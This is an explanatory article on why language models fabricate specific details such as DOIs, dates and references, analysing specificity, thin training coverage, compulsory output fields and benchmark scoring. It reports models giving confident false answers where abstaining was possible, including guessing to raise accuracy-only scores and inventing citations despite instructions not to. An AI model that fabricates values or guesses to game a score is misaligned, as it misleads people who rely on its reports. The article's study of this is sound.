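# Why Language Models Fabricate Details: Specific Requests, Sparse Literatures and Format Pressure

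## What fabrication is and how a model comes to do it

Large language models write text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They answer many factual questions correctly, but they sometimes produce a book title, date, web address or form entry that looks right and is wrong. Researchers usually call this hallucination, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as plausible but false statements. Fabrication is a narrower term for a plausible, specific value that a model supplies and that is false or has no support in the source the user provided. Three conditions make it more likely: a request for exact details, a subject that the training data covers thinly, and an output format with no room for "unknown".

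A single request can be specific, concern a sparse literature and require a fixed format. Suppose a clinician wants the first randomised trial of an app for treating body dysmorphic disorder, a condition in which a person dwells on flaws in appearance that others barely notice. The clinic's software sends the question to a model with a form that has three compulsory fields: title, year and DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent string that leads to one publication). The literature is small. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025) reports more than a hundred trials of digital treatments for depression, about a dozen for binge eating disorder, and fewer still for body dysmorphic disorder. The model, which has no search tool, returns a plausible title, the year 2019 and a well-formed DOI. The completed form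 would look the same whether these details were correct or belonged to no paper at all.

### What counts as fabrication

Some wrong references contain only minor errors. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, treated a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched an actual work, even if other details were wrong. A typical error was giving an author the initials of the previous author on the list. Linardon and colleagues used much the same rule, so they counted a reference with the right title and a wrong DOI as real, with an error.

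Counting a reference as real when the paper exists but the DOI is wrong is sensible for a reader who wants to find the paper, since the title will lead there. It is less sensible for a program that reads only the DOI field. A name with a wrong initial still points to roughly the right person, but a DOI with a wrong digit points to a different article or to nothing. Linardon and colleagues found that when GPT-4o attached DOIs to references it had made up, 21 of the 33 led to unrelated articles. If each field is counted separately, an invented DOI is a fabrication even when the paper exists.

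An omission leaves a value out, so it doesn't mislead readers about what the value is. Walters and Wilder counted a wrong publisher as a substantive error and a missing one as a formatting fault. A model abstains when it lacks the answer and either leaves the field empty or writes "I don't know".

Suppose the clinician had pasted in the trial report. If the model enters 2019 on the form where the report gives 2021, it has misread the document, but if it enters a DOI when the report contains none, it has fabricated the DOI. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace this distinction through earlier research, where "intrinsic" hallucinations contradict the source and "extrinsic" ones go beyond it without necessarily being false. Their definition covers only claims that are false by a declared standard of truth, which may be the document or the world.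 The definition of fabrication is broader when a document is present, since it includes an unsupported DOI even if the DOI later proves correct, because the clinician asked what the report contained.

When a model answers without a source document, a lucky guess counts as a correct answer. OpenAI gives the example of a model that has no information about someone's birthday and guesses "September 10", which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. If the guess is right, it isn't a fabrication, even though the model produced it the same way it would produce a wrong one. Counts of false answers therefore understate how often models guess.

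### How a model produces a value

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK, which is split into D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This process doesn't include looking anything up in a catalogue of papers. When the model reaches the DOI field, the first characters are easy to predict, because every DOI starts with "10." and a number for the registrant. The remaining characters often can't be worked out from any rule, but the software still picks a token at each step.

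The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text that isn't labeled true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow regular patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow, but arbitrary facts can't be predicted from such patterns. OpenAI gives the example of a program that sorts pet photographs, which can learn to tell cats from dogs but can't learn to tell a pet's birthday from its picture, however much it is trained. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining creates pressure towards such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and they relate the size of the effect to the share of facts that appear in that text only once.

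In post-training, developers train the model further, using example answers and rewards for good responses, so that it follows instructions and works as an assistant. This stage removes many false statements and can teach a model to abstain, but it does not always succeed. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They also asked three popular models for the title of his dissertation, and each gave a plausible but incorrect title and the wrong year.

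The models in those tests worked from parametric memory, which is what a model can recall from training without searching or reading a document. With retrieval, software searches the web or a database and puts the results in the prompt, so the model can copy a DOI instead of reconstructing one. If the search finds nothing, the requested format still has a place for a DOI, and the model may fill it from memory.

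A model's own probabilities carry some information about whether it is guessing. A model is calibrated if the probabilities it gives to answers match how often such answers are right. If a calibrated model assigns 80% to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct, to use the figure in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026). Models tend to be well calibrated after pretraining, but post-training can worsen calibration, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Researchers can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and found that stated confidence rises with accuracy but leaves a lot of room for improvement.

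Calibration alone does not prevent fabrication, though. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 birthdays is perfectly calibrated, but almost any date it gives will be false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, that a model could answer every question wrongly, report 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error. The clinician needs a model that leaves a field empty when its confidence is low.

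### Why guessing can pay

Whether a model guesses or abstains depends partly on how developers score it. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0. Answering earns *p* on average and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. They also examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives a little.

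The calculation changes once errors cost something. If a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points.

Suppose the model has narrowed the year field in the clinic's form to four equally likely years, so *p* is 0.25. Leaving the field empty always scores 0. A guess is worth 0.25 points on average under right-or-wrong grading, 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 if a wrong answer loses 1 point, and −2 if it loses 3. A model that is 80% confident in one year should answer when the penalty is 3, because it would gain 0.2 points on average, and abstain when the penalty is 9, because it would lose 1 point on average by answering.

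The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and gave no answer to the rest. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −4.8 points per hundred questions to o4-mini's −56.2.

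In a second run, the researchers told the models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini then almost stopped abstaining, and answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and 76.7% incorrectly. Only about one in eleven of the answers it added relative to the first run was correct. Its parametric memory was the same in both runs, but the added instruction turned most of its abstentions into errors.

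This does not prove that leaderboards cause fabrication in any given model, because the theorem only identifies the behaviour that maximises a score, and developers also care about other things. Training experiments give more direct evidence. In reinforcement learning on short factual questions, the standard reward also depends only on whether the answer is right, according to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). The paper tested a reward that gives an expression of uncertainty the same credit as a correct answer. After training with this reward, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained, abstained on 55.2% of the questions in one set, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. At least in that model, how often it guessed depended on the reward.

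### An identity for false answers

For the clinic's form to contain a false answer given from ignorance, the model must lack the fact, answer anyway, and be wrong. The rate at which this happens is a product of three terms:

P(fact not known) × P(answers anyway, given not known) × P(answer wrong, given both).

This is the chain rule of probability, not a published law of how models behave. It is useful because we can match each risk factor to the terms it raises. A sparse literature mainly raises the first term. Format pressure, the push to supply a value because the output format requires one, mainly raises the second. Specificity, or how precise an answer must be, raises the third, because a guessed year has a fair chance of being right and a guessed DOI has almost none. Specificity often raises the first term too, because a model may have learned a trial's title and year but not its DOI.

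For illustration, suppose a model lacks the DOI in 60% of requests for one, answers half of those anyway, and guesses wrong 99% of the time. It then gives a false DOI in about 30% of requests (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.99). If a compulsory field makes it answer every time, the rate doubles to about 59%. If the model also lacks the year in 60% of requests but guesses among four equally likely candidates, it guesses wrong only 75% of the time, and the compulsory field produces a false year in 45% of requests.

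The nearest published measure comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 short, exact questions. Models answer from parametric memory and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully correct. This roughly covers the second and third terms together, but it excludes lucky guesses, which count as correct. The rate varies quite separately from how much a model knows. GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% accuracy, joint best in the original test, and a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% accuracy and a rate of 26%.

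The gap persists in much stronger models. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' test. It answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score, right minus wrong, of 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly. That is more than half of the 21% it failed to get right. Two Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

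When the value has to come from a supplied document that does not contain it, the third term is 1, because any concrete entry lacks support. The first term is also 1, so the overall rate equals how often the model answers. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) builds a test on this principle. One set of inputs consists of support tickets for phone calls that nobody transcribed, and the form has fields for the customer's mood, the main complaints and a representative quotation. A short program can count the fabrications, since every concrete entry is one.

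In the identity, "not known" includes facts that a model has stored but cannot recall, since the clinician gets the same false DOI whether the fact is missing or out of reach. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measures storage and recall separately. It counts a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it when shown the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model answers correctly more often than not on each of four differently worded questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested, but could not recall 25–33% of facts without first working through intermediate steps. Storage rates are presumably lower for a small clinical literature, because the test facts came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in training.

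The identity leaves out errors on facts that the model knows. Under Calderon and colleagues' threshold, a model can count as knowing a fact and still get it wrong in three attempts out of eight. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) suggests one way this could happen. Across 16 open models, many wrong answers began with the wrong token, and when given the correct one, the model completed the answer and often recognised it as right. Some of these cases are failures of recall that belong in the first term. Others may be slips on facts that the model usually gets right, and such a slip can put a false year in the clinic's form even though the model knows the correct one.

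## Specificity: why exact details are easier to get wrong

A guessed year is more likely to be right than a guessed DOI because there are far fewer plausible years than plausible DOIs. Specificity is how precise an answer must be, and we can measure it by counting the plausible answers. Kalai and colleagues call these answers the response set. In their simplest model of an arbitrary fact, one member of the set, chosen at random, is correct and all the others are errors.

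Response sets range from two answers to millions, so they are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale. If *n* answers are equally plausible, the specificity is log₂ *n* bits. One bit is a choice between two answers, and each further bit doubles the number of answers. A blind guess is right 1/*n* of the time, so each further bit halves its chance of being right.

| Detail | Equally plausible answers | Bits | Chance that a blind guess is right |
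|---|---|---|---|
| Season of birth | 4 | 2 | 25% |
| Year of a trial from the past 16 years | 16 | 4 | 6.25% |
| Birthday (day and month) | 365 | 8.5 | 0.27% |
| DOI suffix of five digits | 90,000 | 16.5 | 0.001% |

The last row is based on the article by Linardon and colleagues. Its DOI ends in 80371, and a model that reproduces the publisher's part correctly still has to generate those five digits.

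The number of possible answers depends on the information the model already has. If it can place the trial's publication during the Covid-19 pandemic, two or three years remain instead of sixteen. The bits needed for independent details add up. A full date of birth takes 8.5 bits for the day and month, plus 6 more if the person could have been born in any of 64 years.

In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) apply a similar idea to whole statements by counting how many people or things each one fits. When they queried Wikidata, a public database of facts, it listed 12,352,844 people, of whom 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London. "Born in England" narrows the possibilities by about 6.5 bits and "born in London" by about 9.2. On their scale, which starts at 0 for a statement that fits everyone, the two statements score 0.28 and 0.39.

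A request can also become more exact by asking for more things. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl et al., 2026) distinguishes this from fineness. Replacing "a skateboarder" with "Tony Hawk" makes a sentence finer, while adding that the skateboarder also set a record gives more information at the same level. On the clinic's form, a field for the exact publication date would be finer than one for the year, while an extra field for the journal would make the form longer and add another chance of error.

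### Arbitrary and patterned details

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, with systematic facts, which follow from a rule. A model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the two compared.

References are arbitrary in this sense, so a model can't work out one it hasn't memorised, but it can still memorise them. Kalai and Vempala point out that a paper's details usually appear many times, on the authors' CVs, on university pages and in several indexes. They conclude that pretraining creates no statistical need for models to fabricate references, and suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity.

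Many details lie between these extremes, because a pattern narrows the choice without settling it. Suppose one journal publishes 30% of all trials of mental health apps. A model that always names this journal will be right 30% of the time, even though hundreds of journals might have published the trial. A single DOI can contain both kinds of detail. In the DOI for the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, a model could infer the journal code and the digits 026, for the year 2026, but not the number 10549 that follows.

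Guesses that follow a pattern are right more often than random ones, but their errors are harder to catch because the reader expects the same pattern. If the form names a digital health journal, the clinician has no reason to doubt it, since such trials usually appear there. The clinician would have noticed at once if a random guess had produced a geology journal. Similarly, when GPT-4o invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, it gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", dated 2002. The subject suits a machine learning researcher and the date is only a year off, so nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong.

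A wrong DOI also looks as plausible as a correct one, but it is easier to check than a wrong journal name. Software can follow the DOI link and compare the title it finds with the one on the form. To check the journal, someone has to find the paper first.

### Multiplying the chances

The effect of adding fields follows from the chain rule of probability. For a form with six fields,

P(all six right) = P(1st right) × P(2nd right, given the 1st) × … × P(6th right, given the first five).

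No factor can be larger than 1, so the chance that all six fields are right can't exceed the chance that the first five are. The two chances are equal only if the sixth field is sure to be right whenever the first five are, as a publisher's name might be once the journal is known.

Suppose a record has six fields and each is right 95% of the time. If errors in different fields are independent, the chance that the whole record is correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Roughly one record in four then contains at least one error, although each field looks reliable on its own.

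Errors are rarely independent, because a model tends to know either most of a paper's details or few of them. For example, a model might know 90% of papers well and get each of a record's six fields right 99% of the time for those papers, but only 59% of the time for the rest. Each field would be right 95% of the time overall, and about 85% of records would be flawless. If every bad record were wrong in all six fields, 95% would be flawless. If no record had more than one error, 70% would be. The average is 0.3 wrong fields per record in every case, so clustering changes only how many records contain errors.

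Errors clustered strongly in the references that Linardon and colleagues checked. Among the 141 that matched real publications, error rates for eight fields ran from about 15% for author lists to 38% for DOIs. If the errors had been independent, only about 10% of these references would have been entirely correct, but 77 (54.6%) were. At most 90 could have been, because 51 had a wrong DOI.

Some of the clustering comes from pooling easy and hard topics, but errors also cluster within a single topic. In the general review of depression, about 42% of the real references would have been fully correct if errors were independent, but 76% were.

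Errors in a reference cluster partly because its fields are related. A wrong year usually brings a wrong volume number, and a wrong journal usually brings a wrong volume, issue and DOI. The order of writing may also contribute, since a model that has already written a false year predicts the next fields partly from that year. For the clinic, clustering means that fewer records contain errors but those records contain more of them, so one wrong field is a good reason to check the others.

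### Do more exact fields lead to more fabrication?

It seems natural to conclude that asking for more exact details produces more fabrication. The argument has four premises:

1. Each added field is another opportunity for a false value.
2. An exact value is right no more often than a coarser value that it implies.
3. Models often know a coarse version of a fact without knowing the exact one.
4. A model that lacks the exact value tends to supply one anyway.

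The first two follow almost entirely from logic. If "1 December 1958" is the right date of birth, then "1958" is the right year, so the full date can't be right more often than the year. Adding fields makes an error somewhere in the record more likely, but the error rate per field may still fall. For example, a field for the article's language would add a small chance of error but lower the share of fields that are wrong, because the answer is nearly always English.

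The other two premises are claims about how models behave, and they need experiments.

### Tests that accept coarser answers

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) tested both claims on models that are now several generations old. Its opening example is a question about the birth date of Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester. In December 2023, ChatGPT's answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, always in 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958. Ordinary tests would mark each answer wrong, so they could not distinguish this model from one that could not give the right year.

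Researchers built a test, GRANOLA-EQ, that accepts correct answers at different levels of detail. It has 12,452 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as where someone was born or who wrote a play. A language model used short descriptions from Wikidata to write coarser versions of each correct answer. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the accepted answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. Each question has 2.9 accepted answers on average. When the researchers checked a sample of 124 questions by hand, they found no factually wrong answers, although some were trivial or no coarser than the one before. A response counts as accurate if it matches any accepted answer, and a separate score for informativeness gives less credit for coarser matches.

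They then tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, using only what the models had learned in training. When the models answered in the usual way, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. The larger model's answers failed the strict standard on 50.5% of questions, and only about one in nine of those answers was right at a coarser level. When the models could not give the correct town or day, they rarely gave the region or year instead.

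The same models did much better with a method called DRAG (decoding with response aggregation), which samples several answers to a question and asks a model what they have in common. The three dates for Bils become "1958", and answers with nothing in common become "I don't know". With this kind of aggregation, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. For the smaller model, DRAG cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Telling the model it could answer "I don't know" cut them by about as much, but the model then abstained on 20% of questions, compared with 7% under DRAG. With DRAG, it gave a correct but coarser answer to 20% of questions.

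These results support both premises for PaLM 2. The models often had coarse knowledge when they lacked the exact fact, but by default they still gave an exact answer.

Later experiments extend the finding to newer models. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, sampled 100 answers to each SimpleQA question from a small Llama 3 model and grouped those with the same meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they added the groups closest to it and had GPT-4o write a vaguer statement to cover each larger set. The more of the model's answers a statement covered, the more often it was true. The same happened on 4,289 questions people typed into Google. Jiang and colleagues treat abstention as the vaguest possible answer, since it rules nothing out.

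Their examples also show how vagueness can make an answer less useful. A model trained on these rewrites turned "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" into a statement that he was born in 1994. When asked for still more certainty, it wrote that his birthday was not a common one, which doesn't help someone who needs the date.

Ellinger and colleagues looked for the same relationship across 16,689 questions from four tests, using five open models, one of them also in a reasoning mode. Their granularity score runs up to 100, with lower scores for more specific wording. The correct answers to questions that models got wrong averaged 45.8, compared with 59.4 for questions they got right. Across the four tests, average accuracy rose from 5% to 43% as the required answers became less specific.

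This is a correlation across tests that also differ in other ways. SimpleQA, for instance, uses questions that were hard for GPT-4. Granularity tracked accuracy more consistently than answer length or word frequency did, which makes the result more convincing but doesn't isolate the cause. The models' wording bears more directly on the fourth premise. Wrong answers were slightly finer than correct ones (66.0 against 69.6, where lower is finer), and the models often answered at the level of detail the question implied even when they could not support it.

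Image classifiers can also gain specificity by giving up some correctness, and vice versa. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) addresses this by using 3,000 bird photographs to train a classifier to be both specific and correct.

### Cues, lucky guesses and partial answers

Exact wording can help a model when the user supplies the details. If the clinician gives the trial's title and authors, the model has fewer papers to choose from and more cues for recalling the right one. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models store many facts that they can't readily recall, so a good cue can matter a great deal. Asking the model to supply exact details doesn't by itself narrow the choices.

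However, if a form adds a title field before the DOI, writing the title may help the model recall the DOI. The chain rule allows this, because it compares fields within one completed form, not the results of two different forms. A longer form could therefore do better than a shorter one when the extra field comes early and the model knows the answer to it. If the model gets the title wrong, that could lead it to the wrong DOI.

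Coarse answers are also easier to guess, a problem that Yona and colleagues raise themselves. A model might correctly say that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia without knowing anything about the person. Suppose a model knows 40% of a set of birthdays and guesses the rest at random. It will get about 40.2% of the exact dates right, but 55% of the seasons, because a quarter of its guesses at the season succeed. The 15-point gap comes entirely from lucky guesses, though it looks like extra knowledge of seasons.

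If a share *k* of answers is known and blind guesses succeed with probability *c*, accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives (accuracy − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which recovers the 40% in both cases. The correction is harder to apply to GRANOLA-EQ because nobody knows how often an educated guess based on a name would be right, so some of the 20-point gain may come from guessing. Luck is less likely to explain the Mark Bils result, since three sampled answers all gave the correct year when several dozen were plausible.

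Requests for more exact details lead to more fabrication only if the model fills in details it doesn't know. It could leave them blank, but models don't usually do this unprompted. Kalai and colleagues suggest this is because the usual benchmarks, like exams, give no credit for leaving out a doubtful detail. A student bluffing in an exam likewise writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn".

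Simple instructions can change this behaviour, with mixed success. When Yona and colleagues told PaLM 2 to match the detail of its answer to its uncertainty, it gave coarse answers much more often. Jiang and colleagues found that their Llama model, given a similar instruction, tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of its confidence. More elaborate methods rewrite uncertain claims one at a time. Goren and colleagues found that rewriting these claims works better than deleting them. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) develops a similar method for AI agents.

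A model that doesn't know an exact detail can sometimes give a less specific answer that is still useful. Someone who asks for a date can use the year, and someone who asks for a town can often use the country. But half a DOI doesn't lead to a paper, so a model that doesn't know an identifier can only honestly leave the field empty.

The argument therefore holds for a model that fills every field, provided the new fields don't help it recall the others. If a model abstains well, asking it for more detail mostly reveals how much information it lacks.

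### Exact details and narrow topics

Researchers also use "prompt specificity" to mean how narrow the topic is, rather than how exact the requested details are. Linardon and colleagues compared general reviews of a disorder with specialised reviews of digital treatments for it. Both prompts asked for about 2,000 words and at least 20 citations, so the model had to supply the same kinds of bibliographic detail in each, and only the breadth of the topic changed.

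A narrow topic mainly affects whether the model knows the fact. It doesn't necessarily enlarge the response set, and can even shrink it, since fewer papers could be the answer. Einstein's birthday is an exact detail, at 8.5 bits, but Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get it wrong because it appears so often in the training data. Whether anyone has run a randomised trial of an app for body dysmorphic disorder is a question about a narrow topic, but the answer is yes or no, so a random guess would be right half the time. The clinician's request for a DOI is difficult because the detail is exact and the topic is narrow.

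A higher fabrication rate in specialised reviews would thus be evidence about thin coverage, but little evidence about exact fields. Even the higher rate is not consistent. Across the three disorders, GPT-4o fabricated 24% of references in specialised reviews and 17% in general ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Linardon and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Google's Bard got none of ten references right on a broad topic. On a narrower topic, all five of its references had the titles of real papers but the wrong authors.

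A clean test of exactness would ask for the same paper's decade of publication, then its year, full date and DOI. GRANOLA-EQ comes close, because all the accepted answers to a question concern the same fact. But it varies how precise an answer the scorer accepts for the same question, so it can't show directly how much fabrication a more exact request would add.

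## References, identifiers, links and package names: which details get invented

Bibliographic records come close to that cleaner test because a single paper has a year, a page range and a DOI, and publishers' databases hold the correct value of each. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared nine fields of the same model-written records in BibTeX, a plain-text format for storing references. The models could search the web, whereas earlier tests mostly made models work from memory.

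### Nine fields of the same record

Each prompt gave the title and first author of a real paper and asked for its BibTeX entry. The 931 papers came from artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Some were among the most cited papers from 2010 to 2022, others were in the bottom quarter for citations in their journal or conference, and the rest appeared in 2025 or 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote an entry for every paper, for a total of 2,793 entries. A field counted as right if it matched any citable version of the paper, including a preprint.

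The models got 83.6% of fields right, but only 50.9% of entries were right in every field. Field accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones.

| Field | All papers | Popular | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry type (article, book and so on) | 91.1% | 99.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| First author | 91.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 88.3% | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
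| Journal or conference | 87.6% | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Volume | 83.3% | 89.8% | 82.5% | 57.2% |
| Title | 80.6% | 90.6% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Pages | 77.5% | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 75.5% | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Issue number | 72.0% | 74.1% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| All fields | 83.6% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

The scores for authors and titles are weak evidence of recall, because the prompt supplied both. Rao and Callison-Burch counted the author field as correct if the first author's surname matched. When they required every surname to match, accuracy fell by 11 points, often because the model had cut the list short. Most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting.

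Among the fields that the prompt left out, the models got the year right more often than the page range or the DOI, as expected, since a year has fewer plausible values. But the issue number had the lowest accuracy of all, even though a journal might publish only a dozen issues a year. The models left it out of 24.9% of the entries that should have had one.

Omissions made up about three-fifths of all errors. Of all scored fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partial matches, 1.8% had no identifiable source and 1.0% came from a different paper. By the definition used here, models fabricated between 2.8% and 6.3% of fields, depending on how many partial matches count as false. Even the lower figure may be slightly high, because the model that judged unclear cases labeled the entry type "misc" as fabricated when "article" was correct, while a human checker labeled it a partial match.

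Rao and Callison-Burch conclude from the drop on recent papers that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. GPT-5 got 85.1% of the fields right on 49 papers it didn't search for, nearly all of them popular, which supports their conclusion. But the search tools probably contribute to the drop as well. On papers about artificial intelligence, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain that difference, because both groups appeared after GPT-5's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2024. Search engines, however, may not have indexed the newest papers yet. Gemini got 83.4% of fields right on recent papers and the other two models only about 55%, which also suggests that search quality matters.

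A model that searches for a paper doesn't necessarily copy the paper's details from what it finds. A clinician who asks for a trial published this year can therefore get a wrong DOI even when the model finds the right paper. The vendors' interfaces don't show whether the model copied the DOI from a page or reconstructed it after the search.

### Several errors in one entry

If errors occurred independently in each field, an accuracy of 83.6% would leave 24% of entries fully correct with eight fields and 20% with nine. The actual share was 50.9%, so errors cluster in the same entries, as they did in the references that Linardon and colleagues checked. This clustering also appears within each group of papers.

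| Papers | Fully right if errors were independent | Fully right in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 47% | 64% |
| Little-cited | 16% | 47% |
| Recent | 1% | 30% |

The middle column multiplies the nine field accuracies for each group. It is slightly too low because some entries have no volume or issue number, but that effect is far too small to explain the gaps. Averaging a good model with two weaker ones doesn't fully explain them either. On recent papers, Claude got 54.7% of fields right and 28.8% of entries fully right. If errors were independent, under 1% of entries would have been fully right.

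The same clustering explains why Gemini got more fields right than Claude (88.9% versus 80.4%) but produced about the same share of error-free entries (53.6% versus 53.0%). Claude's flawed entries had more errors on average, but someone who needs every field to be correct would do about as well with either model.

Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of error. In whole-entry substitution, the model returns the details of another paper. When they asked GPT-5 for a 2016 paper about relapse after surgery for a cancer of the urinary tract, it returned a different 2016 paper on the same disease by the same first author, with that paper's journal and DOI. An isolated error affects one or two fields of an otherwise correct entry. Gemini, for example, identified a well-known 2012 conference paper correctly but gave its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556, a range of the same length.

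Substitution would explain why errors in some fields of a reference predict errors in others. The DOI was wrong 91% of the time when the year was wrong, and 98% of the time when the journal or conference was wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest checking the author, year and journal to catch substitutions. In the urinary cancer example, only the journal would have revealed the error.

However, substitution was rare. Of the 1,372 faulty entries, 895 had one or two errors, and only 14 had three or more fields taken from another paper. The remaining 463 had at least three errors of mixed kinds. Missing fields count as errors in these figures, so much of the clustering probably comes from entries in which a model left several fields blank. Those blanks are inconvenient for the clinic, but they don't give anyone a wrong DOI.

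### Is a missing identifier a warning sign?

Without a search tool, models can do far worse on identifiers. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Boudourides (2026) gave gpt-4.1-mini the authors, title and year of 50 publications about COVID-19 and required it to return a structured record with seven other fields, including the DOI and the full date. The model left the DOI blank for 38 publications. All 12 DOIs it supplied were wrong. Eight led nowhere, and four led to other records.

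The model did better on dates only in that it nearly always got the year right, and the prompt had supplied the year. It usually gave the month and day as 1 January, and only about one full date in ten was correct. Because the format requires a full date, a reader who sees "2021-01-01" can't tell whether the paper appeared on that day or the model had only the year.

The instructions for this test didn't mention leaving the DOI blank, but the model left it blank for three-quarters of the papers. In another test, Boudourides asked the same model about 1,532 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850, and allowed an empty entry for anything unknown. The model still gave birth dates for about 70% of the philosophers, and 73% of those dates had no support in either Wikidata or DBpedia, another public database. The unsupported share was 80% for place of birth but only 40% for citizenship, which is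 easier to guess. A value missing from both databases isn't necessarily false.

The model abstained much more readily on DOIs than on birth dates. If models leave out identifiers mainly when they are inventing a reference, a missing identifier could be a sign that the reference is fabricated. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested this idea in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and other neurological emergencies.

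On 10 March 2026, researchers asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 each for ten references on each of ten topics, with web search switched off and an instruction not to fabricate. Two specialists searched databases for all 300 references without knowing which model had written each one. They found at least one inaccuracy in 55.0% of the references and could find no trace of 28.3%. DeepSeek wholly fabricated 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok 50%.

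Among the fabricated references, 54.1% had no identifier (a DOI or the number that the medical database PubMed assigns to a paper), compared with 26.0% of the others. Readers need to know how often a reference with no identifier is fabricated, and the published percentages imply the following numbers.

| Model | Fabricated, among references without an identifier | Fabricated, among references with one |
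|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 16 of 42 (38%) | 11 of 58 (19%) |
| Grok-4 | 30 of 54 (56%) | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 6 | 8 of 94 (9%) |
| All | 46 of 102 (45%) | 39 of 198 (20%) |

Part of the overall contrast comes from pooling the models, because GPT-5.3 and Grok often omitted identifiers and often fabricated references, while DeepSeek seldom did either. For Grok's references, the gap between 56% and 43% could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek attached an identifier to every reference it made up, so looking for missing identifiers would not have caught any of them.

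A missing identifier is therefore weak evidence that a paper doesn't exist. It mostly shows that the model couldn't supply the identifier. In Boudourides' test, all 38 references with blank identifiers were real publications. With search switched on, the models in Rao and Callison-Burch's study also left out the DOI for 16% of real papers that had one.

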